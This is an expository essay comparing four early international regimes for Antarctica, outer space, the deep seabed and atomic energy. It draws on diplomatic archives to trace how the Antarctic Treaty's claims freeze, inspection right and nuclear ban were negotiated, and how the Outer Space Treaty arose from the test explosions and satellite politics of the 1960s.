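# Anticipatory international regimes for Antarctica, outer space, the deep seabed and atomic energy, and their bearing on AI

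## The four regimes and the terms needed to compare them

An anticipatory regime is a set of international rules, or an international body, that states create before the harm it addresses has occurred on a large scale. Governments often act only after a disaster. In September 1986, for example, they adopted two conventions on notification and assistance in nuclear accidents, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Between 1957 and 1994, they acted at least partly in advance in four domains: Antarctica, outer space, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and the civil use of atomic energy.

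States can create a rule, an institution or the power to enforce early, without creating all three together. A rule is an obligation on states to do or refrain from something, such as the ban on military bases in Antarctica. An institution is a standing body with members, meetings and usually a staff. The power to enforce is the ability to detect a breach and impose consequences on the state responsible. In 1967 states agreed on rules for outer space without creating a body to run them. The atomic energy agency that began work in 1957 had a right to send inspectors, but its founding text contained no general ban on making nuclear weapons.

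### What states agreed, and what was happening at the time

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. They were the countries whose scientists had been active in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a coordinated programme of research (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Science was still the main activity on the continent when they signed. Nobody was mining there, and most studies of its mineral deposits date from the 1970s and 1980s (Rabitz, *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction*, 2023). The treaty reserves the region south of 60° South for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961). Seven states claimed territory in Antarctica. Article IV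 imposes a claims freeze, under which the treaty neither recognises nor denies existing claims and bars new ones.

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect on 10 October that year. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik 1 less than ten years earlier, in October 1957. Both superpowers had since flown satellites and crews, but no one had yet landed on the Moon. Article II sets out the rule of non-appropriation, under which no state may claim space or a celestial body as its own (United Nations, 2002). On the Moon and other celestial bodies, the treaty forbids military bases, manoeuvres and the testing of any weapon, much as in Antarctica. In orbit around the Earth, it forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of State, in *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, calls the treaty the second of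 the "nonarmament" treaties.

The International Seabed Authority has a longer and more interrupted history. It rests on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature on 10 December 1982 and covers almost every use of the ocean. Part XI of the convention governs the Area, the legal term for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Area attracted interest for its metals, above all those in polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, manganese, copper and cobalt. Rabitz traces the first wave of interest to the 1970s, when investors expected shortages on land and overestimated how easy the nodules would be to lift. Interest faded in the 1980s as the technical difficulties became clear, so states were writing rules for an industry that had explored and tested but not begun to produce. The convention took effect and the Authority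 came into being only on 16 November 1994. By then states had revised the mining terms in a separate implementation agreement to win over major maritime powers, "notably the United States" (International Seabed Authority, 2022).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of a speech that President Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly in December 1953. Its statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and took effect on 29 July 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom already had nuclear weapons, but civil nuclear power had barely started. The Soviet Union had run a small power reactor at Obninsk since 1954, and Britain opened its Calder Hall station in October 1956. The statute requires the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The agency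 uses safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, to check that nuclear material does not go to weapons. Under the statute, safeguards cover the agency's own projects and whatever else states ask it to cover.

### How well the label fits

The atomic agency was anticipatory only in a limited sense. It opened in 1957, twelve years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it was late as a response to nuclear weapons in general. But it did anticipate the danger that a country might accept a reactor and fuel for electricity or research and then divert the material to a bomb. That danger still lay mostly in the future, because few countries had reactors.

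Nuclear weapons had also affected outer space before the Outer Space Treaty. Starfish Prime, an American high-altitude nuclear test in July 1962, had damaged several satellites, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty had outlawed further tests in space in 1963. The Outer Space Treaty addressed something that had not yet happened, the permanent stationing of nuclear weapons in orbit, but it built on the General Assembly's call in October 1963 for states to refrain from this. In Antarctica, the territorial dispute was older than the treaty. The Antarctic Treaty's preamble expresses the aim that the continent should "continue" to serve peaceful purposes, which fits an agreement to preserve an existing condition better than one to restore a lost one.

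The seabed regime fits the definition most closely, because there was no commercial mining in the Area in 1982 or in 1994. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*, attributes the long absence of seabed and space mining to economic and technical causes. This shows a difficulty in judging any regime of this kind, since the absence of harm is poor evidence that the rules worked if the activity was too expensive to take place.

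### Commons and common heritage

Three of the regimes apply to a commons, an area outside any state's accepted jurisdiction. There is no universally agreed list of such areas. Pelton, Mishra and Vitoloni's *Mining the ocean floor vs mining the Moon* cites a United Nations task team that named four: the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. Rabitz adds that these areas are more than the space left outside national jurisdiction, because states have chosen to create a distinct body of international law for each. Antarctica fits the definition only partly, because seven states have territorial claims there that are suspended but not abandoned.

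Reactors and fuel stores stand on the territory of states, so atomic energy is not a commons. The IAEA statute requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Its inspectors enter a country under an agreement with that country's government, whereas under the Antarctic Treaty no state can close ground in Antarctica to inspection.

Pelton and colleagues observe that people often confuse a commons with the common heritage of mankind (recent texts say "humankind"). Anyone may enter a simple commons, and those who take something from it generally keep it. Common heritage means that no state owns the resource and that the gains from it must be shared. The Area is the main example. Article 137, in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), vests all rights in the Area's resources in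 "mankind as a whole", with the Authority acting on mankind's behalf. Article 140 requires the Authority to provide for equitable sharing of the financial and other economic benefits. The Outer Space Treaty uses softer language. It calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires that they benefit all countries, but it has no formula for dividing revenue and no body to collect it.

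The difference mattered most to developing countries. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, they feared in the 1970s and early 1980s that only states with money and technology would profit from the seabed, the Moon and the asteroids. They got the principle included in the law of the sea convention and the Moon Agreement of 1979. The Antarctic agreements do not contain it, and the institute thinks it cannot be applied in Antarctica because seven states claim territory there.

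### How a treaty comes to bind a state

For the treaties discussed here, signature shows that a government accepts the text and means to proceed, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state commits to carrying the treaty out only through ratification, a formal act of consent that each state completes under its own constitution, often after a vote in parliament. It then deposits a document with the depositary, the government or official that keeps the record. A state that did not sign in time can usually join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. The treaty begins to bind the states that have consented when it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that.

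The conditions for a treaty's entry into force determine which states can hold it up. The Antarctic Treaty required ratification by all twelve signatories. The United Kingdom ratified first, on 31 May 1960, and Argentina, Australia and Chile last, on 23 June 1961. For more than a year, any signatory that had not yet ratified could have stopped the treaty from taking effect. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five ratifications, including those of the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

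To take effect, the IAEA statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the deposits recorded in the United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), twenty states had ratified by 19 July 1957, but the Soviet Union was the only one of the five among them. The other four deposited their ratifications on 29 July, together with Australia and Brazil, and the statute took effect that day for 26 states.

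The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. States are legally equal and international law has no legislature, so a group of states cannot make law for the rest. This holds even when a treaty's wording covers every state. Article 137 of the law of the sea convention provides that "No State shall claim or exercise sovereignty" over the Area, but the convention as a treaty binds only its parties. In 2025 these were 169 states and the European Union, but not the United States.

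As an important exception, a treaty rule can become customary law and bind states that never joined the treaty. This can happen if states generally follow the rule and do so because they regard it as law. Whether a particular rule meets these conditions is often open to dispute, and a state outside the treaty has strong reason to argue that it does not.

A regime's reach depends on how many states have joined and on whether they include the states capable of the activity it regulates. The Australian Institute of International Affairs counts 17 states that have ratified the Moon Agreement, none of which is a major space power likely to mine on its own in the near future.

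### The regimes side by side

In the table, "consultative parties" are the members of the Antarctic Treaty that take part in its decisions. They are the twelve original members and any later member for as long as it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station. Other members are bound by the treaty but have no vote.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | International Seabed Authority | International Atomic Energy Agency |
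|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 1959, in force 1961 | Signed and in force 1967 | Convention signed 1982; in force and Authority founded 1994 | Speech 1953; statute signed 1956, in force 1957 |
| First parties | Twelve signatories, plus Poland by accession | At least five states, including the Soviet Union, the UK and the US | 119 delegations signed on the first day; Fiji also ratified | 26 states, including Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the UK and the US |
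| Main prohibition | Military activity, nuclear explosions, new territorial claims | National appropriation; weapons of mass destruction in orbit; bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies | Claims to the Area; mining outside the Authority's rules | Military use of the agency's assistance |
| Standing body | Consultative meetings since 1961; secretariat since 2004 | None of its own; a United Nations committee serves as the forum | Assembly, 36-member Council, Secretariat; a mining arm, the Enterprise, not yet in commercial operation | General Conference, Board of Governors, permanent staff |
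| Means of checking | Observers from consultative parties may inspect any place at any time | Reciprocal visits to stations on celestial bodies, after notice | The Authority may inspect mining installations in the Area | Agency inspectors, design reviews and material accounts where safeguards apply |
| Decision rule | Approval by every consultative party | None | Consensus first; failing that, usually two-thirds, with a blocking right for groups of states in the Council | Simple majority for most questions; two-thirds for the budget and some others |
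| Way of amendment | Unanimity of consultative parties, then ratification by all of them | Acceptance by a majority; binds only states that accept | For mining rules: approval by Council and Assembly, then ratification by three-quarters of parties; binds all | Two-thirds vote in the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of members; binds all |

A right to inspect does not in itself include a power to enforce. An Antarctic observer's report goes to the other consultative parties, but the treaty sets no penalty for a breach, and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every state involved consents. In space, the right to inspect is missing where it would matter most. The ban on weapons of mass destruction covers orbit, but the right to visit applies to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not to satellites.

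The atomic agency has the most developed procedure of the four for handling breaches. If its inspectors find one, they report it to the Director General, who refers it to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off assistance and demand the return of materials, and the agency can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. These sanctions matter much more to a country that depends on the agency's help than to one that does not. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

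Amendment rules matter in early agreements because the drafters know little about the activity they are regulating and are likely to need corrections. Under the IAEA's rule, a two-thirds majority can bind the remaining members, who can leave if they object. The IAEA's *Statute* page lists three amendments made this way, all to the article on the Board of Governors. According to the IAEA, two more, which the General Conference approved in 1999, still lack the necessary acceptances. Under the Outer Space Treaty, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so different parties could end up under different versions of the text. In Antarctica, a single consultative party can block a change under the ordinary amendment procedure, but a party without a vote is deemed to have withdrawn from the treaty if it fails to ratify an amendment within two years of its taking effect.

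## What the diplomatic records show about the Antarctic Treaty

The United States has published much of its internal debate on Antarctica in the 1950s, and historians have since studied British, Australian, Indian and New Zealand files. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), a study of the American papers, suggests that they are so informative because officials saw little urgency in the subject, which may have made them franker in meetings and the government readier to release the documents later. Readers can use the papers to compare what governments said publicly about the treaty with what they wanted from it.

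### Seven claims and two reservations

Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, circulated a draft policy on Antarctica to planners for the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy. The draft listed the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, France, Argentina and Chile as claimants. Two large sectors had no claimant. Three claims overlapped on the peninsula nearest South America, which the British called Graham Land, the Chileans O'Higgins Land and the Argentines San Martin Land, as TIME reported in October 1959. British and Argentine parties had clashed at Hope Bay on the peninsula in 1952.

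The United States and the Soviet Union made no territorial claims and recognised none, but both reserved their rights. The American case rested on discovery and scientific work, some of it inside sectors that allies claimed. The Soviet case rested on a voyage by Thaddeus von Bellingshausen in 1819–21. The American draft called this "tenuous", but it also warned that recent Soviet activity could support claims that Western governments would find hard to refute.

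Some of the seven claims were also weak. Gaston (1996) found in *New Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961* that New Zealand had done little to establish its authority over its sector, the Ross Dependency. Its government wanted to avoid drawing attention to the claim and hoped for an international agreement that would spare it from having to prove its case.

### From failed plans to an invitation

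In 1948 the United States proposed placing Antarctica under a United Nations trusteeship, a form of supervised administration that the UN used mainly for dependent peoples. It then suggested a condominium, in which it and the seven claimants would merge their claims and govern jointly. Neither plan won agreement. Both affected the claimants' sovereignty, and in 1957 the State Department still doubted that Argentina and Chile would give up sovereignty even to a joint body of friendly states. The condominium also excluded the Soviet Union.

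Sixty-seven countries took part in the International Geophysical Year, and the claimants set their territorial disputes aside for its eighteen months. It also brought the Soviet Union to Antarctica. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, an intelligence estimate of 11 February 1958, counted five Soviet bases, with another to follow that year. Only the American effort was larger, and the agency expected the Soviets to stay after the research programme ended.

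American planners at first recommended a formal United States claim rather than a shared regime. Their draft of May 1957 set a tentative date of 1 January 1959, the day after the Geophysical Year closed, because an earlier claim might disrupt the scientific cooperation. One of their stated objectives was to keep control with the United States and its friends and to "exclude our most probable enemies". Two and a half years later, the United States signed a treaty that barred new claims and gave the Soviet Union an equal vote.

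### The argument in Washington

Paul Daniels, the State Department's special adviser on Antarctica, argued for an international regime at two meetings with the Joint Chiefs of Staff in January 1958. At the first, he said that such a regime would avoid the question of sovereignty and guarantee access to the whole continent. Admiral Arleigh Burke replied that the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in the New Zealand sector, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). At the second meeting, Burke objected that the United States kept its agreements and the Soviets did not. Daniels answered that the United States could watch the Soviets better inside a regime than without one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the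 Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958).

The dispute reached Eisenhower on 6 March 1958. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) record Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saying that he had at first shared the Chiefs' wish to shut out the Soviet Union and claim territory. He had changed his mind because most of the other countries would not support exclusion and he saw no way to push the Soviets out except by force. He now thought that demilitarising the whole area would satisfy legitimate American aims.

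Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, did not want the Soviet Union in the group that would run Antarctica. He cited America's unhappy experience of negotiating with the Russians and warned that other countries' interests might differ from those of the United States. He also feared that Moscow would turn the proposal to its own advantage and suggest the same arrangement for other parts of the world. Eisenhower pointed out that Burke had not dealt with the possibility of a Soviet base, which the United States could remove only by force. Burke said he doubted that bases in the Antarctic were feasible. If he was right, the treaty would protect the United States from very little, but the territory he wanted to claim would also have had little military use.

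Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defence, opposed any agreement with the Soviets that the United States could not enforce. He thought it should conclude one when it was ready to enforce it, "not years before", an objection that applies to any anticipatory regime. Dulles accepted that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes soon. He compared it to Alaska, which had seemed of little advantage when the United States bought it, and said any cost of enforcement was perhaps 25 years away. Eisenhower foresaw "a very tough inspection problem" but later approved the policy.

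The order in which the United States acted probably mattered. The CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse to attend if Washington made a claim and then called a conference to freeze all claims, but would probably attend if neither power had made a claim. The United States invited eleven governments in early May 1958 without making a claim. In his public *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower presented the proposal as a way to continue the cooperation of the Geophysical Year after it ended. He did not repeat Dulles's point that the Soviets were already there and would not leave.

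### Secret talks and a six-week conference

The twelve governments prepared for the conference in sixty secret meetings over about eighteen months, according to Paul Berkman's essay for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary, *Common interests in the international space of Antarctica*. According to Beck's *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59* (1985), the personal papers of Admiral Dufek, a Pentagon official, cover the first 26 meetings and show where the draft treaty came from.

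American and Soviet diplomats settled much of the substance of the treaty between themselves. On 11 May 1959 Daniels had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, and wrote up their conversation in *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (Office of the Historian, 1959). Menshikov foresaw no major difficulty over inspection, and the two men found that their positions on territorial claims were similar. After two more meetings that week, Daniels thought they still disagreed only about how to settle disputes and which other countries could join.

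The membership question was partly about China. In *Cold Calculations*, a history that draws on several countries' archives, Musto found that Daniels wanted to keep the People's Republic out of the treaty but hoped it would follow the treaty's example. The final text allowed any member of the United Nations to accede, but required the consent of every consultative party for other states, including the People's Republic, which did not then hold China's seat at the United Nations.

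The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959 under an American chairman, Herman Phleger. He reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference* that it divided its work between two committees and started from the preparatory group's draft articles. Relations between the superpowers were unusually good. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States in September, and the British delegate found the Soviets more cooperative than at any recent conference he could remember. The treaty was ready for signature on 1 December, five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed. Twelve governments signed the treaty, though an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian mistakenly gives the number as 18.

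### How the claims freeze works

Article IV has two paragraphs. The first has three clauses, which protect every legal position that existed when the treaty took effect.

- Clause (a) provides that nothing in the treaty is a renunciation of a right or claim that a party has already asserted. This protects the seven claimants.
- Clause (b) extends the same protection to a "basis of claim", meaning facts such as discovery or exploration on which a state could found a claim later. The United States and the Soviet Union needed this clause because they had reserved rights without asserting them.
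- Clause (c) leaves each party free to recognise or reject the claims of others, as it did before. Australia can therefore treat its sector as Australian while Russia treats it as nobody's.

The second paragraph provides that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, or create any right of sovereignty. It also bars new claims and the enlargement of existing ones.

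In general international law, a state strengthens its title to territory by acting as the government there, and other states can weaken that title by ignoring it. The second paragraph of Article IV suspends this process. A Soviet station from 1956 might still count towards a Soviet basis of claim, but running it after the treaty took effect in June 1961 did not strengthen that basis, and Australia did not weaken its own claim by letting the station stay. New Zealand no longer had to build and patrol to maintain a doubtful claim. The drafters achieved this without deciding who owned any territory, which the plans of 1948 had not managed. The dispute over ownership remains, and the suspension lasts only while the treaty is in force.

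### Peaceful use and the right to inspect

Article I bans military activity but allows military personnel and equipment to be used for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. The American programme depended on the Navy, and Daniels told Menshikov that other countries also needed the exception. This exception makes violations harder to identify. Burke had observed in January 1958 that a state could easily convert an airfield to military use.

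Article VII addresses this problem with a right to inspect any place in Antarctica at any time, including equipment, and ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. Parties may also observe from the air. Each party must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. Each party's observers are its own nationals, and while on duty they answer only to its courts.

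American officials wanted this right for several reasons. Daniels had argued for the regime as a way to watch the Soviets, Quarles had demanded an agreement that the United States could enforce, and Eisenhower had worried about how to check compliance. The text grew stronger in the preparatory talks, where Daniels and a Soviet diplomat, Yuri Filippov, agreed in April 1959 that they could drop a proposed limit on the number of observers. Both superpowers also gave up little by granting the right, since it exposed research stations in Antarctica but none of either country's own territory.

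### How the nuclear ban arose

Argentina proposed the ban on nuclear explosions in Article V, which was adopted over American opposition. India had suggested banning nuclear tests in Antarctica in 1956, as part of a wider plan for the continent, but under pressure from the claimant states it never put the plan before the General Assembly. The preparatory group barely discussed the subject, partly because some delegates feared a deadlock. According to Musto, all twelve delegations accepted from the start that Article I ruled out nuclear weapons tests. The dispute was over "peaceful nuclear explosions", which some American scientists hoped to use for digging harbours, extracting minerals and exploring the Earth's crust.

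On 19 October Argentina surprised the conference by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France objected, and Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day. The southern countries kept pressing the issue, and Australia pointed out that winds would carry any fallout from Antarctica over its population. On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise that allowed peaceful explosions after notice and consultation. The United States agreed, and only the Soviet Union opposed it. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, the Soviet delegates said that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. They argued that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so they would accept only a complete ban or no article at all.

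Politics in Argentina then ruled out the compromise. The public there was still alarmed by ARGUS, a series of US nuclear tests over the South Atlantic in 1958. On 10 November the Argentine Congress resolved that there should be no nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the next day its delegation went back to supporting a permanent ban. The Soviet position kept changing. On 11 November the Soviet delegates were open to exceptions by unanimous consent, and on 17 November they proposed a total ban that any later international agreement on nuclear energy would override if all the parties had joined it.

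Phleger accepted a ban with that condition on 24 November, saying he did so only to obtain a treaty. His State Department colleagues had meanwhile realised that the Atomic Energy Commission had never expressed a special interest in using such explosions in Antarctica. The Soviets wavered again over their own condition. According to an Australian account, they gave way after finding themselves outnumbered eleven to one. All twelve delegations agreed on Article V on 28 November. The article also prohibits the disposal of radioactive waste, for which British officials had thought Antarctica suitable.

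Argentina helped shape the Antarctic Treaty alongside the two superpowers, although it had no nuclear weapons and little military power. Its signature was necessary, and to get it the United States gave up a freedom of action it had defended for weeks.

### What officials thought the continent was worth

American officials put a low value on Antarctica's resources. At a National Security Council meeting in January 1956, Eisenhower suggested that even if explorers found minerals, the cost of extraction would make their value "highly problematical", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). In the draft policy of May 1957, officials wrote that the continent had "little or no present economic value", but that its importance might increase greatly with new knowledge and technology. In 1958 the CIA noted Soviet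 whaling and prospecting but did not expect economic interests to influence Soviet decisions much.

The United States at first meant to include natural resources. The plan that the CIA assessed in February 1958 would have set up a regime for their "regulated development, utilization, and conservation". The treaty contains no rules on minerals, most likely because such rules would have reopened the question of ownership. To license a mine or share its revenue, the parties would have had to decide whether the claimant, the regime or nobody had the right to the ore, and Article IV worked by leaving that undecided. No mine was in prospect, so they could wait. They later addressed minerals in a 1988 convention, which never took effect, and in the 1991 Madrid Protocol, which banned mining.

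Opinions on Antarctica's military value were less consistent. The CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a current military interest there beyond the usefulness of scientific data, and thought they were unlikely to base submarines or test missiles there. Dulles was thinking twenty or more years ahead. In a January 1959 report, the State Department warned that a Soviet presence less than 1,500 miles from South America could unsettle the region in a "missile jittery environment". Phleger later recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could reach southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctica, and that this had made an agreement urgent. His recollection is weaker evidence than the 1958 minutes because by then he was explaining a treaty he had negotiated.

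### Scientific goodwill, denial and low stakes

The archives are good evidence of what officials argued and when they changed their position, but weaker evidence of why. The council's minutes are summaries, and the people in them were trying to persuade one another. Dulles may have wanted at first to exclude the Soviets, or he may only have said so to win over the Chiefs. The same doubt applies to diplomats. When Argentine officials told an American envoy in Buenos Aires that public opinion constrained them, he suspected they had helped to stir it up.

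The published record also has gaps. The Office of the Historian prints documents "subject to necessary security considerations", and the draft policy of May 1957 is missing text just before the recommendation to make a claim. The largest gap is on the Soviet side. Musto's evidence on Soviet motives in the nuclear dispute consists mostly of conflicting guesses by Western delegates. Phleger thought the Soviets might be seeking an advantage in the test-ban talks at Geneva, while the British thought the Soviets feared a disguised American weapons test.

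Berkman's explanation centres on science, which he sees as a bridge the Geophysical Year had built between the superpowers. The records support part of this. The research programme supplied the list of twelve governments and a working example of a truce over claims, and the United States held back a claim in 1957 out of concern for the programme. The CIA, which had no reason to flatter the Soviets, judged that they were there in large part for science. But the same American planners intended to claim territory as soon as the programme ended. Henry Dater of the State Department wrote in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

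Beck argues instead, in *Fifty years on*, that governments cared more about denying a rival an advantage in Antarctica than about using it for military purposes. He cites John Heap, a long-serving British polar official, who thought the parties gained little from the treaty and signed because of what they might lose without it, above all out of "fear of chaos" over the claims. Beck's explanation has the best support in the American papers. Dulles and Eisenhower accepted Soviet participation because they could not remove the Soviets from Antarctica, and a demilitarised continent was the next best outcome. The explanation also fits Australia and New Zealand, whose governments feared Soviet bases to their south. For the Soviet Union it remains an inference, although Soviet writers did warn of a Western military threat in Antarctica.

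Low stakes help to explain why governments accepted the terms. None had to close a base or give up income. By mid-November 1959 the State Department had concluded that a nuclear ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect the status of nuclear weapons in places that mattered more. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because Antarctica was worth no more in 1948, when the American plans failed. By 1958 the Soviet Union had bases there, and the United States had stopped asking the claimants to merge or surrender their sovereignty.

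The stakes were low only if the treaty did not become a model for other places. Burke had feared that the Soviets would propose the same scheme elsewhere, and the Defense Department told the State Department that it could accept the treaty only if it set no precedent for outer space. But when Phleger defended the treaty before the Senate in June 1960, he presented it as a precedent for disarmament and space law.

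## What the diplomatic records show about the Outer Space Treaty

American officials drafting rules for the Moon in 1966 took the Antarctic Treaty as a model, as Phleger had suggested to the Senate six years earlier. For much of the rest, they could copy resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. In December 1961 the Assembly had endorsed the principles that international law applies in space, and that all states may explore space but none may appropriate it. In October 1963 it called on states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction there. In December 1963 it adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles, with rules on astronauts, damage, private operators and harmful experiments. These resolutions were recommendations and not binding in themselves, but through them the superpowers had publicly accepted most of the treaty's content more than three years before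 they signed it.

### Nuclear explosions in space

In 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, suggested a defence against Soviet missiles. He thought that if the United States exploded a nuclear bomb high enough, the Earth's magnetic field would trap the released electrons, forming a shell of radiation that might disable any missile passing through it. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025) describes how the military secretly tested the idea in August and September 1958 with ARGUS, the series of explosions that later alarmed the Argentine public. The field did trap the electrons, and Eisenhower's science adviser reported that they might damage electronic equipment in space and disrupt radio.

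The largest test, Starfish Prime, took place on 9 July 1962. A rocket from Johnston Island in the Pacific carried a 1.4-megaton warhead to an altitude of about 400 kilometres, where it exploded. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, streetlights went out and burglar alarms rang. Communications between the United States and Australia failed for twenty minutes. The explosion also added high-energy electrons to the Van Allen belts, the natural belts of radiation around the Earth. The electrons damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites, including the Soviet Kosmos 5, the American Telstar 1 and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1.

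The Soviet Union exploded four nuclear weapons in space in 1961 and 1962, two of them during the Cuban missile crisis. One of these sent a current through 350 miles of telephone line in Kazakhstan, fusing it, and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

Less than a month after Starfish Prime, President Kennedy asked his officials whether more tests would "make a lunar journey prohibitive", and told them to drop any they could do without. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in space. By Buono's count, the two powers had already carried out nine, so governments acted only after they had seen the damage. But they acted on bombs in orbit before either side had put one there.

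### Orbital bombs and spy satellites

Many American officials doubted that bombs in orbit were worth having. In 1958 Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, forbade the Air Force even to plan for them. The CIA judged in 1962 that such weapons would be worse than ordinary missiles in accuracy, reaction time and choice of targets until the end of the decade. In September that year Roswell Gilpatric, deputy secretary of defence under Kennedy, announced that the United States had "no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit". A declassified paper from the NRO, which runs America's spy satellites, quotes his statement.

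Not everyone agreed. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that orbital bombs might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack harder to get away with. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected that progress might make orbital bombs competitive with missiles launched from land or submarines. They also feared that a ban without inspection would let the Soviet Union develop such a weapon in secret while the United States did not.

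The United States valued spy satellites far more than orbital bombs. The satellites photographed the closed Soviet Union, and Soviet diplomats had long said that this violated their country's sovereignty. The CIA worried that Moscow would demand a ban on spy satellites in return for a ban on orbital bombs. When Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1962, an American committee at first recommended opposing it because it did not provide for inspection. Kennedy asked whether a simple declaration, which each side would check by its own means, might still serve American interests. He approved that approach on 2 October 1962, over the Joint Chiefs' objections. Two weeks later, Soviet officials replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

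In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, dropped that condition and offered a ban "here and now". According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, an archival study of how Washington meant to verify the ban, Moscow still insisted that nobody inspect payloads before launch. That suited the United States, which had secret payloads too. By then the Soviet Union had also stopped objecting to reconnaissance from space. Buono attributes this to the growing usefulness of its own spy satellites and to Moscow's realisation that secrecy led the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength.

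The Soviet change of position also settled a legal argument over whether space was more like airspace or the high seas. States have sovereignty over the air above their territory, so if space were like airspace, a satellite would need permission from every country it crossed, whereas if space were like the high seas, the satellite could pass freely. M. J. Peterson found in *The Use of Analogies in Developing Outer Space Law* (1997) that the high-seas analogy won acceptance once Moscow changed its position. The analogy gave diplomats a familiar rule to adopt, but the timing suggests that the Soviet Union changed its position more because of its interest in its own satellites than because of the analogy.

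### Rival drafts and a trade

In February 1966 the Soviet Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American probe followed within months. The State Department worried that astronauts might arrive before any binding rule against territorial claims existed. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and his ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, submitted the American draft on 16 June. Goldberg (1966), in *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, urged governments to "allow no delay". As its title indicates, the draft left out the space between the Moon and the Earth, where the United States had its satellites. The Soviet draft, submitted the same day, covered all of outer space.

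Goldberg later recalled that the two delegations were in 80 percent agreement when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. The Americans soon accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any of their plans. Buono reconstructs two disputes that were harder to settle.

The United States wanted access at all times to any installation on the Moon or another celestial body, as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union would accept only visits "on a basis of reciprocity", arguing that an unannounced arrival could endanger a base and its crew. American negotiators feared that Moscow would use the phrase to turn visitors away, since it could refuse to inspect anyone else's base and then say that nobody had a right to inspect its own.

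Moscow in turn demanded that any country that let one party track satellites from its soil do the same for all the others. It feared that American allies would shut it out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the United States could open its own territory but could not commit other governments, and that if Moscow persisted, the superpowers might be the treaty's only signatories. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with Washington, objected as well. In the autumn the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits, in exchange for the Soviet Union dropping its demand for equal access to tracking stations.

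Developing countries influenced the text too. The preamble to the Soviet draft said that space activities should benefit all peoples, whatever their level of development. Brazil wanted this in Article I, where it would have legal effect, and the final text has it there. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, asked unsuccessfully for space powers to be required to provide facilities to other states. India thought it "disastrous" that the drafts banned nuclear weapons in space but not conventional ones, and it also failed to get them changed.

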